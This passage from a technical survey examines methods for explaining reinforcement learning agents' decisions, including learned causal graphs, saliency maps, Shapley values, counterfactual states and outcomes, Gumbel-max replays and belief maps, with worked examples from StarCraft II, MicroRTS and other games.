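In one local example, the friendly (blue) side is constructing barracks while the enemy (red) side produces a Heavy unit. The graph contains the chain blue barracks → blue Ranged → red Heavy. The first arrow is positive and the second is negative, meaning that more barracks lead to more Ranged units, which reduce the enemy's Heavy units. In the recorded game, a Ranged unit from the new barracks later destroyed a red Heavy. The chain is close to an opportunity chain, but its arrows have no actions attached, so the listener has to infer that the agent will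 train Ranged units.

#### Rules and habits in one graph

Yu and colleagues hold the action fixed when they test for an arrow, so their graph describes how the game responds. The MicroRTS graph has quantities as its nodes and leaves the action out, so an arrow can reflect the rules, the agent's habits, the opponent's habits or a mixture of these. Unlike the hand-drawn graph, a learned graph of this kind would differ between a skilled agent and a random one. The learned graph could also change if the same agent met a different opponent.

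The mixture explains how the graph can contain loops. In the same example, blue Heavy and blue Ranged units negatively affect each other. The rules contain no such conflict, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a trade-off in what the agent chooses to produce. Each arrow runs from a present quantity to a later change, so the loop is logically consistent, but one expert in their study found it hard to understand at first.

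The loop may also be a by-product of the method. As printed, the algorithm predicts the change in Heavy units without using the current number of Heavy units. Suppose the agent stops making each kind of soldier once it has enough, and both numbers tend to be high late in the game. When it has many Ranged units, the agent probably has enough Heavy units too and has stopped making them, so the algorithm may add an arrow showing that Ranged units suppress Heavy units. The reverse arrow can arise in the same way. Zhang and colleagues include game time as an input to reduce such errors, but time is an imperfect substitute for the missing number.

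The paper's sensitivity check gives another reason for caution. Both arrows of the loop disappear when the interval widens from 95% to 99%. Narrowing it to 90% adds five arrows, including those from blue base to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavies. Both of these follow from the rules, since only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavies. The standard 95% graph therefore includes an uncertain trade-off but omits two enabling relations that are certain. The base arrow is probably missing because the agent usually has exactly one base, so the data contain little variation from which to estimate its effect.

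#### Predicting actions, and run times

For the numerical tests, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action to the graph as a variable. They predicted each action from its parents, weighting parents with stronger arrows more heavily, and compared the results with a linear model and a decision tree that used all the state features. The table also gives the time taken to build the global graph. PC and FCI are standard discovery algorithms that use conditional independence tests.

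| Task (number of features) | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC | FCI | CausalXRL run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (4) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander (8) | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel (12) | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite (14) | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

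CausalXRL is 2.7 points below the tree in CartPole and 5.7 points above it in MicroRTS-Lite. Zhang and colleagues say its advantage is much larger in the complex tasks, but its lead is smaller in PongDuel (1.9 points) than in LunarLander (3.6).

The advantage may not come from the causal graph. BART combines many trees, so it could beat a single tree without any graph, and a fair comparison would include a BART model that uses all the features. The test also covers only moments when the action has a parent in the local graph, and it checks the arrows that lead into the action, while the strategic explanations rely on arrows between quantities, such as the one from barracks to Ranged units.

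The speed advantage is real but matters little when choosing between the two explanation methods. PC and FCI may test a pair of variables many times under different conditions, whereas Yu and colleagues, whose method was not included in this comparison, test each pair once. With 14 features, even the slowest algorithm takes less than half a minute, and it runs only once.

Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as "causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior". The graphs are meant to match what the policy does in the recorded games, not to recover the computation inside the network. This limit is sensible because the graph, like the surrogate tree, cannot distinguish between networks that play identically. The chain from barracks to Ranged units to enemy Heavies can describe how the agent tends to win even if nothing in the network represents that plan.

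### What recorded behaviour can reveal

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish questions about seeing, doing and imagining. In the depot example, a seeing question is how often barracks follow a depot in the record. A doing question is what would happen if someone made the agent build a depot. An imagining question is whether the barracks in this particular game would have appeared without the depot. They place "why" questions in the last group. Replay data are enough to answer the seeing question directly, but the other two need further assumptions or experiments.

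Simulating the most likely future shows what would probably follow if the agent took a given action. To work out how one particular game would have gone under a different action, the program must also keep that game's random influences the same. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to infer those influences from what happened, change the action, and run the model again with the same influences. The contrastive chains of Yu and colleagues omit the inference, so they compare what generally follows from two actions.

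#### When something relevant is missing

Both methods assume that the chosen variables include everything that matters. Related work on agents that learn a graph to improve their own performance makes the same assumption. *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge* (2024) assumes there are no hidden common causes. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), which uses the same test as Yu and colleagues to decide whether to include an arrow, requires a fully observable state.

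An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the enemy is near the base half the time, but the record does not include whether it is near. The agent trains marines 90% of the time when the enemy is near and 10% of the time when it is far away.

| Enemy | Base survives with new marines | Base survives without them |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 60% | 40% |
| Far away | 100% | 100% |

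In the record, the base survives 64% of the time after the agent trains marines and 94% of the time when it does not. Marines look harmful because the agent trains them when it is in danger. If someone chose the action at random, the base would survive 80% of the time with new marines and 70% without. In the notation of da Costa Cunha and colleagues, with u for the hidden variable, the two calculations are

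seeing: Σ P(survives | a, u) P(u | a)

doing: Σ P(survives | a, u) P(u)

They differ because the recorded action carries information about u. If the record included the enemy's distance, the analyst could calculate the effect separately for near and far enemies, then average the two effects, weighting each by how common that case is. Without the distance, the analyst may be able to use a related variable instead, or may have to report a range of possible effects.

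A record of everything the agent observed avoids the problem of hidden common causes, since only those observations and chance can have influenced the agent's choice. But explanation systems shorten the record to make it readable. Zhang and colleagues assume that their quantities include all the relevant variables, while the MicroRTS agent receives 6,912 numbers, including every unit's position and health. Counts of units don't show whether the enemy is next to the base, for example. Shortening the record can therefore create a hidden common cause. *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (2024) addresses the harder task of learning a graph from offline data when some of the state is hidden.

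#### When the agent rarely tries something

In BuildMarines, more workers collect more minerals and so bring in more money, but the graph that Yu and colleagues learned has no arrow from workers to money. They attribute this to the agent building too few workers during exploration to reveal the effect. If the number of workers hardly varies when the other inputs are the same, the test cannot detect their effect, and the missing arrow means only that the data contain no evidence of one. Without that arrow, an explanation of why the agent built a worker could not mention money.

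Yu and colleagues are less careful about a similar gap in LunarLander. Their graph has no arrow into the variable that records whether the craft has come to rest, and they conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. But the task rewards resting, and a craft comes to rest at most once per game, so the arrow may be missing because the data contain too few examples.

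A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state causes a more general failure. Transitions from the same state then never differ in the action taken, so the test cannot detect any effect of the action. The proof does not cover this case because such data violate the faithfulness assumption. Some randomness in the agent's behaviour is therefore useful, and Yu and colleagues added noise to the LunarLander policy when collecting samples.

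Enabling relations are hard to learn from a trained agent's games alone. Barracks require at least one depot, but additional depots don't affect whether they can be built. To detect this, the program needs attempts to build barracks without a depot. A trained agent has learned to avoid these, but games from early training contain them. Those games are some of the most valuable data for learning the rules, though they are unhelpful for the decision tree, which should imitate the finished agent.

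The agent's habits can also create false patterns, even when nothing is hidden. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this "policy confounding". *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that a policy influences both earlier and later observations, which produces correlations that hold only on the agent's usual routes. If an agent always builds its second depot just before it has enough money for barracks, a program might treat the depot as a sign of available money. *Bad Habits* exposes such shortcuts by changing the environment to force the agent onto a different route.

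A method can also miss an arrow in the causal graph when an effect is delayed. Yu and colleagues look for effects from one step to the next, but a depot takes time to construct. If each step covers only a second, the depot's effect on the available barracks appears many steps after the order to build it. *D3HRL* (2025) searches for causal relations that span several steps, but it is designed to help agents learn, and it also assumes that the data include every relevant cause.

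### Other learned causal explanations

da Costa Cunha and colleagues propose a simpler system, ExplainableSCM, which trains a neural network to predict the next state from the present state and action. It then measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each variable. The pole's angle ranks highest in CartPole and the horizontal position in LunarLander. The predictions correlate almost perfectly with the real next states (0.9997 and 0.994), and the rankings vary on average 82% less between similar states than random rankings do.

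Random rankings are a very weak comparison, since almost any fixed procedure is more stable than chance. The system also does not test for causal arrows, so it may rely on the kind of correlation that caused errors in the untested network in BuildMarines. Its measure of importance includes the environment's response but not the policy, so it can show that the pole's angle affects the next state without showing that the agent uses the angle to choose an action.

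*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) turns a causal graph into sentences about events that unfold over several steps. The graph can come from an expert or from data. To answer a question of the form "why is this value below average?", the program traces back through the value's causes, including those at earlier steps, to find what pushed it down or up. In the introductory example, a patient's mobility is poor because of poor health, mostly due to old age, although his nutrition is good. The program can also trace forward from a cause to its effects, which is the direction a distal explanation needs. Dhami and Kersting apply the method to two agents in a coin-collecting game, where the explanations show differences in how the agents behave.

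Granger causality, one of the discovery methods the paper lists, draws a causal arrow from one time series to another when past values of the first help predict the second. It could therefore draw an arrow where there is only a habit, such as always adding a worker after a depot.

#### Disturbing the actions on purpose

Randomly altering an agent's actions removes much of the doubt about causes inferred from its recorded behaviour. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to every action of a trained agent and record the total reward. Because the shifts are random, no hidden variable can influence both the shifts and the reward. A program then condenses each episode into one summary cause that responds to the shifts and predicts the reward. They prove that, for a certain class of systems,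 if an exact summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and offset.

The method revealed a bias in an agent that swings a pendulum upright. The agent earned more when it swung clockwise than when it swung anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For a second pendulum agent, the analysis indicated that more torque in one direction near the end would help, and in the recordings the pendulum tipped over on the corresponding side. In a simulated table tennis task, rewards were low when the robot arm swung forward too early. Balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table were also harder to return, which matched the positions of 400 balls that the robot missed.

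These results explain why a policy succeeds or fails over whole episodes, but not why it chose one action, and they contain no chain from that action to a later one. Small shifts also suit continuous actions such as torque better than a choice between a depot and barracks. Kekić and colleagues suggest disturbing the numbers from which a policy draws its discrete choices. In StarCraft II, this would occasionally make the agent order barracks before it has a depot, or build the workers it usually neglects, adding transitions missing from its ordinary games. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models, generating counterfactual examples before learning a graph because ordinary data cover too few cases where a model's decision might change.

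## Changing the state or the action to see what matters

Kekić and colleagues disturbed every action in an episode, which shows what an agent's success depends on. To explain a single choice, a program can change either the state or the action at that moment and compare the results. Changing the state requires only the trained policy, but changing the action also requires a way to work out what would have happened next.

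### Crediting features of the present state

A saliency map is a heat map showing which regions of the agent's input, usually a game screen, most influence its output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes several ways to make one. The Jacobian method calculates how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The perturbation method, introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), blurs one small region at a time and measures the change in the policy's output. Object saliency covers a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour and measures the change in the Q-values.

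People easily read too much into these maps. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a map may highlight a gap in the wall of bricks. People often take this to mean that the agent has learned to aim the ball through such "tunnels". Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with it, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right.

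In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The experimenters replaced the score with a constant, a falling number or random numbers. The agent's reward dropped by different amounts, but the highlight hardly changed. So the agent's play depended on the score, but the map didn't show how. The measured highlight on enemies had almost no relation to their distance from the agent, although closer enemies seemed to stand out more. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away also had almost no effect on the highlight.

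Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents from saliency maps. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further test. They advise using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game itself. Blurring pixels is a poor substitute, because it produces screens the game never shows and doesn't correspond to any event in the game, such as an enemy moving two squares.

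#### Shapley values

The StarCraft II agent's nine variables already have meanings, so there is no need to interpret pixels. The difficulty is how to divide the credit when several variables produce a choice together. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by treating the features as players who cooperate to produce a result. The credit for feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

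where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of features that excludes i, and v(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in C come before i, and the second is how much the result changes when i is revealed. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over all possible orders.

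Suppose the agent has four units and three barracks and is certain to build a depot. With invented numbers, the probability of a depot is 0.25 if we know neither variable, 0.50 if we know only the number of units, 0.35 if we know only the number of barracks, and 1 if we know both. With two features there are two orders, so

φ(units) = ½ [ (0.50 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.35) ] = 0.45

φ(barracks) = ½ [ (0.35 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.50) ] = 0.30

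The two credits add up to 0.75, the whole rise from 0.25 to 1. An explanation from the 2020 distal method would mention only the units here, but the Shapley calculation gives barracks 40% of the credit.

#### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three kinds of result v: the agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), its outcome (the return it will collect) and a prediction (someone's estimate of that return). When v is the outcome, the agent acts on partial information whenever it is in the state under study and acts normally in every other state.

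Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each move costs 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the goal by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Direction and distance receive equal credit throughout:

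| Junction | Behaviour: the turn it takes | Outcome: its return | Prediction: the estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but doesn't change the return. At the second, a car that turned at random would score (9 − 1) / 2 = 4 points on average instead of 9, so the two features share a credit of 5. The last column compares each estimate with the average of 8.5.

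Explanations can mislead when they confuse outcomes with predictions. In one noughts-and-crosses position, an agent has to block its opponent's winning line. When Beechey and colleagues explain the outcome, the opponent's two marks receive the most credit. When they explain the prediction, every square receives zero, because both sides play perfectly and every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to forecast the result. Several earlier studies calculated Shapley values for the agent's value function. Those values explain a forecast, but a reader might take them as reasons for the agent's behaviour.

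The table can also mislead, because it gives distance half of the credit for the car's behaviour even though the car follows only the arrows. This happens because Beechey and colleagues fill in unknown features by averaging over the states the agent visits that match the known ones. On this trip, "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow, so the turn can be inferred from the distance. An alternative is to fill in each unknown feature without regard to the others. Direction then gets 0.5 and distance gets 0, which matches how the car works, but the calculation requires running the policy on signs that do not exist, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer to avoid such states because they consider the policy's response to them uninterpretable.

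The choice depends on the purpose. The Pong agent that tracked its opponent's paddle had learned from games in which the paddle followed the ball. Averaging over the states it visited would credit both the paddle and the ball, whichever one the agent used. Only an unusual state, with the two far apart, can show which one it was. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms".

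Even the outcome version does not give a distal explanation. It could show that the StarCraft II agent would receive less reward if it chose its next building without knowing how many barracks it had, but it would leave out the marines and the attack that connect that choice to the lower reward.

### The nearest state with a different choice

A counterfactual state is one where the agent would choose a different action, but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the current state. When a state has nine variables, a program can find a counterfactual by moving a value across a boundary of the surrogate tree. This approach fails for a game screen, because altering a few pixels can change a neural network's choice without making a difference a person could see. Saulières found only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states.

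Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train a network to draw the altered screen. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the present screen into 16 numbers. Training removes from these numbers any information about which action the agent would choose.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities together.
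3. To ask about another action, the program takes the agent's internal representation of the screen and shifts it gradually until the agent's network favours that action. It penalises large shifts, so that the result stays close to the original.
4. The generator draws a new screen from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right on a generated screen with one enemy missing. The picture suggests that the enemy affected the choice, but it doesn't show what the agent would do later. Olson and colleagues leave the long-term effects of following a policy to future work.

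Generated screens can be wrong in obvious ways. In a comparison that Saulières reproduces, the agent moves right in Ms. Pac-Man, and each method generates a screen meant to show when it would move left. The screen from Olson's method doesn't contain Ms. Pac-Man. The later method in *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) draws at least part of her. It sorts recorded screens by the action the agent chose and trains a network to translate a screen from one group to another. It needs only recorded states and actions, while Olson's method also needs access to the inside of the agent's network.

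One check on both methods uses a Space Invaders agent that cannot see its own cannon, because its trainers hid that part of the screen. When Huber and colleagues used the methods to generate states in which this agent would do the opposite, neither method moved the cannon. This is consistent with the agent's inability to see it, but a generator that never moved the cannon for any agent would also pass the check.

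#### States the agent can reach

Two states can look alike but be many moves apart. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent makes the requested choice. It prefers sequences that are short, that the agent is likely to follow, and that reliably end in the requested choice despite random events. The second preference matters when, for example, a door opens with either a red or a blue key and the agent always fetches the blue one. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had the red key" is true but misrepresents how this agent plays.

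The program builds a tree of possible futures, with a state at each node and an action on each branch. It tries promising branches more often, repeats each sequence several times to estimate how often it works, and returns the best state in which the agent takes the requested action.

Suppose the StarCraft II agent has four units and someone asks why it doesn't attack. The answer from the surrogate tree is that the agent would attack if it had more than 18 units. RACCER would add a route to such a state, perhaps building a depot and then training marines. If the agent would take this route itself, the answer comes close to a distal explanation in reverse, because it starts from the later action and lists the actions that lead to it. It still doesn't show that each of those earlier actions was necessary.

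Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In one, the agent has to get a clear shot at a dragon while trees and walls grow back. In the other, it crosses a frozen lake where some moves fail.

| Measure | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
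| Answers in which the agent takes the requested action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Answers that obey the game's rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, since it visits only real states and discards those in which the agent doesn't take the requested action. Its competitor was designed for images, which may have put it at a disadvantage. RACCER also leaves more questions unanswered, but in 80 of its 123 failures in the dragon game, a well-trained agent would never choose the requested action. For example, if the dragon is on the far right, the agent never needs to move left. It would be useful to tell the user that the agent wouldn't take the action in any state it could reach, but a failed search alone can't justify that claim.

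The routes are less convincing. The authors estimate that the agent had on average only a 21% chance of taking every action on the route in the dragon game, and 40% on the lake. They calculated this by converting Q-values into probabilities, but a trained agent of this type normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. So many of the routes are possible in the game but unlike what the agent would do.

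#### A bike-sharing system

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. Their agent moves bikes between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Its state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to numerical data and compared it with three versions of RACCER on 100 states. RACCER-Advance replaces the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of action sequences over many generations. RACCER-Rewind changes the agent's recent actions instead of its future ones.

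| Method | Preparation | Time per answer | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

All four methods answered 99% of the questions, but the questions were easy because any change of action counted as an answer. An action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so a state in which the agent would move nine bikes instead of ten would count, though people are unlikely to ask about that difference. The answers are also hard to read. Even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 features, and a person can't tell which of the 12 made the difference. The plausibility test checked only three rules about station capacity, so some of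 the 82% may be impossible in other ways.

The generator is faster overall if many people will ask questions, since its 16 hours of training take about as long as 300 answers from RACCER. The search methods also need a simulator that can return to any earlier state, and the researchers had to add this function to the bike simulation.

### What another action would have led to

A counterfactual state doesn't show the consequences of an action. COViz, by Amitai and colleagues, shows them in short clips, placing what happens after the agent's chosen action beside what would happen after a different one. If the agent chose to build the depot, one clip might show it going on to build barracks and train marines, while the other might show it attacking at once and losing its army.

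*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, the paper that presents COViz, acknowledges that such clips don't explicitly answer "why?", so a viewer has to infer what the agent prefers from the difference in outcomes. The paper therefore combines the clips with bar charts that divide each action's expected return into kinds of reward. In StarCraft II, the bars might show that attacking at once should destroy more units and that building the depot should lead to more destroyed buildings, while the clips would show how those outcomes come about.

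If an agent's action is replaced for only one step, the agent can undo the change at its next move. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the alternative continue for a chosen period. It uses language models so that people can ask questions in ordinary language. One model chooses the explanation tool and its settings, and another describes the resulting graphs in words. Three more write, check and repair program code when a question needs it. A simulator, rather than a language model, calculates the consequences.

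The test case is a set of four connected water tanks. The agent controls two pumps and has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. The system accepts three kinds of alternative:

- A specific action, such as setting pump 1 to 2.5 volts.
- A style of behaviour, such as "more conservative".
- A different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off.

For the second kind, the program alters the agent's recorded actions by the rule

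new(t) = new(t−1) + α [ recorded(t) − new(t−1) ]

An α between 0 and 1 makes the changes more gradual, and an α above 1 exaggerates them. If the recorded voltages are 2, 4 and 4, an α of 0.3 gives 2, 2.6 and 3.02. The simulation smooths the recorded voltages without taking the new water levels into account. A conservative agent would respond to the water levels as they changed, and might do better or worse.

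In one example, the agent's action at first moved the level in one tank away from its target, and the question was what the opposite behaviour would have done. In simulation, the opposite behaviour reduced this deviation but caused a larger one in the other tank, making overall control worse. The explanation correctly linked this to the pumps feeding several tanks at once. Here the answer does concern a later event, and the evidence for it comes from the simulator.

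Kim and colleagues tested the choice of tool on 90 questions. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples, and the smallest model they tried scored 88.7%. These scores show that the system usually runs the right calculation, but they don't measure whether the final text is accurate. Kim and colleagues judged that only from selected examples. A language model could use general knowledge of tanks to write a plausible reason that the graphs do not support.

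### Keeping the luck the same

Suppose the agent built a depot and then lost its base to an attack. If the base survives in a simulation where the agent builds a marine instead, the marine may have saved it, or the enemy may have fought worse this time. To find out whether a marine would have saved the base in the original game, the program has to keep that game's random influences the same.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, offer a way to do this. Their model separates each random event into known probabilities and hidden noise. Every possible outcome i receives a score

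score(i) = ln p(i) + g(i)

and the outcome with the highest score happens. Here p(i) is the probability of the outcome given the state and action, and g(i) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, calculated as −ln(−ln u) from a number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, each outcome wins exactly as often as its probability requires. To ask what another action would have done, the program changes the probabilities and keeps the noise.

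Suppose the base survives with probability 0.6 after a depot and 0.8 after a marine, and the noise is 0.20 for survival and 1.00 for loss.

| Action (invented numbers) | Score for survival | Score for loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build depot | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 1.00 = 0.08 | Base lost |
| Train marine | −0.22 + 0.20 = −0.02 | −1.61 + 1.00 = −0.61 | Base survives |

With this noise, the marine would have saved the base. If the noise for loss had been 2.00, the base would have fallen either way. We never observe the noise, but we know that the base was lost, which rules out every value that would have let it survive. The program draws many values consistent with the base being lost and replays the game with the marine for each one. In this example, the base survives in half of these replays. A fresh simulation would have put its chance of survival at 80%, because it doesn't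 use the evidence that this game was unlucky.

The same procedure can continue over many steps, with the policy choosing each later action. It could then show whether the marines in this particular game would have appeared without the depot, which is what matters for a distal explanation.

The 50% depends on an assumption that can be tested only by someone who controls the source of the randomness, because the test requires playing the same moment with the same luck under both actions. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 alone are compatible with any answer from 50% to 100%. If the luck after building a depot were independent of the luck after training a marine, for instance, the answer would be 80%. The Gumbel model gives the lowest figure because it changes an outcome only when the change of action favours the new outcome over the old one, so a base that survived with the depot would certainly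 have survived with the marine. This is reasonable for soldiers defending a base, but it might not hold if training a marine provoked a different kind of attack.

### What a model-free agent and its logs can support

The methods differ in whether the policy and replay data are enough. The table assumes that the policy is still available to answer queries.

| Explanation | What it needs besides the policy | Possible from logs? |
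|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The state to explain | Yes |
| Shapley values for behaviour | Typical states | Yes |
| Shapley values for outcomes | Typical states, rewards and next states | Yes, if the logs cover the relevant states |
| Generated counterfactual state | Many states and the actions taken in them | Yes, but some will be impossible |
| Reachable counterfactual state | An environment that can return to a given state | No |
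| Simulated alternative action | A simulator or a learned model | Only after fitting a model |
| Replay with the same luck | Transition probabilities and an assumption about the noise | Only after fitting a model |

Shapley values need a summary of the states the agent normally visits, and old logs distort this summary because they include states that only earlier versions of the agent reached. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where they could calculate the exact answers. They weighted each logged step by the probability of its action under the final policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. For example, if the final agent builds a depot with probability 0.8 and an earlier version did so with probability 0.2, a logged step in which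 the earlier version built a depot gets a weight of 4. The weights reduced the error in the estimates, but fresh data from the final agent still gave better estimates, and weighting cannot make up for states missing from the logs.

They also trained networks to estimate the Shapley values, because exact calculation becomes impossible as the number of features grows. The StarCraft II agent's nine variables form 512 sets, but 36 features form almost 69 billion. Training converged reliably in a version of Mastermind with 36 features, though nobody can check those estimates against the true values.

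For outcomes, Beechey and Şimşek used the agent's stored experience to learn how missing information affects the return. This took fewer training updates than learning from newly collected experience. The stored steps must include rewards.

The simplest way to get a counterfactual state is to search the logs for one, which Olson and colleagues did as a baseline. They recorded 25 million steps and, for each question, retrieved the most similar state in which the agent had taken the other action. Retrieved states are real, so they can't contain 1.99 barracks or lack Ms. Pac-Man. However, even 25 million steps did not always include a state close to the one in question. This should be less of a problem with nine variables than with a screen, provided the program puts the variables on a common scale. The program should also check which action the final policy would take in the retrieved state,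 since the recorded action may have been random exploration.

A program can fit transition probabilities to the logs, both to simulate alternatives and to replay events with the same luck. Hidden causes and rarely tried actions can make these probabilities wrong, just as they can make a learned causal graph wrong. The risk is greater in a replay because the program also uses the probabilities to infer the luck. If the logs omit the enemy's distance from the base, a base that fell because the enemy was near will look like one that fell through bad luck, and the replay's conclusion about the marine will include that error.

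## Finding out what future the agent expects

Simulating an alternative action shows what would probably happen now, which may differ from what the agent expected when it chose. Suppose early attacks nearly always failed while a StarCraft II agent was learning. The agent may build a depot even where an attack would win, because its estimates come from those lost games. The expected defeat explains this choice, even though a simulator would show a victory. Here, "expected" refers to the future events that went into the agent's estimate of an action's value, whether or not the agent stores them anywhere.

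### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that an agent's value estimate cannot reveal which future events the agent expects. In their example, the agent moves up or down twice, and rewards are not discounted. From the starting state, moving up leads to state 1 and moving down leads to state 2. In state 1, moving up earns 2 points and moving down earns 1. In state 2, moving up earns 1 point and moving down earns 2.

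The best possible return is 2, and the agent can get it by moving up twice or down twice. Someone who knows only that the starting state has a value of 2 cannot tell which route the agent will take. (The paper prints the second route as starting in state 1, which must be a mistake.) The theorem covers tasks with more than one optimal policy, but a value can be ambiguous even when only one policy is optimal. In the toy version of BuildMarines, with γ = 0.9, building the depot had a value of 0.81 because a marine was certain to follow two steps later. A 90% chance of a marine one step later would give the same value.

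Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can produce explanations of this kind. The example supports a narrower claim, because it is limited to a single number, and people explaining an agent often have more information than that.

| Available information | What it reveals in the example |
|---|---|
| The value of the starting state | Nothing about the route |
| All the Q-values | The best moves in each state, but not which state follows a move |
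| The policy | The first move, but not where it leads |
| The policy and a simulator | The route the agent will take |
| Logs of the finished agent's games | The routes it has taken |
| A complete record of training | The routes behind each estimate |

The route an agent takes can differ from the experience it learned its estimates from. Yau and colleagues list several reasons, including chance events, differences between the training and test environments, biases in the learning method, and the reuse of old transitions. So even a perfect simulation of the trained agent may not show the future it expects.

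A complete record of training would be enough to find out what future the agent expects. Each Q-learning update depends only on the starting values, the learning rate, the discount factor and the transition used, so anyone who saved these in order could repeat the training and collect the information then. Ordinary replay data seldom show which transitions the agent trained on, how often, or in what order, so in practice one has to collect the information while the agent learns.

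### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues do this with a belief map, H(s, a). For each state and action, the map lists every state-action pair the agent might meet later, with the expected number of visits to each. Later visits count for less, by the same discount factor as rewards. Whenever the program updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

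Here 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current state-action pair and zeros elsewhere, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The rule is the Q-learning rule with 1(s, a), which records the visit, in place of the reward.

In the toy game, with α = 1, the map for building the depot fills up as follows.

| Games played | Depot | Barracks | Marine | Q-value of building the depot |
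|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

After three games, the map contains the barracks and the marine that give the depot its value. The Q-table does not keep this sequence, but the map records it without anyone having to draw a causal graph.

The map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward, then adding up, gives the Q-value:

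Σ H(s, a)[x, y] × R(x, y) = Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states x and actions y. In the last row of the table, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the sum is 0.81.

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this condition holds throughout training. At the start, every entry in both tables is zero, so it holds trivially. Suppose it holds before some update. Multiplying the updated map by the rewards gives

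(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a\*) ]

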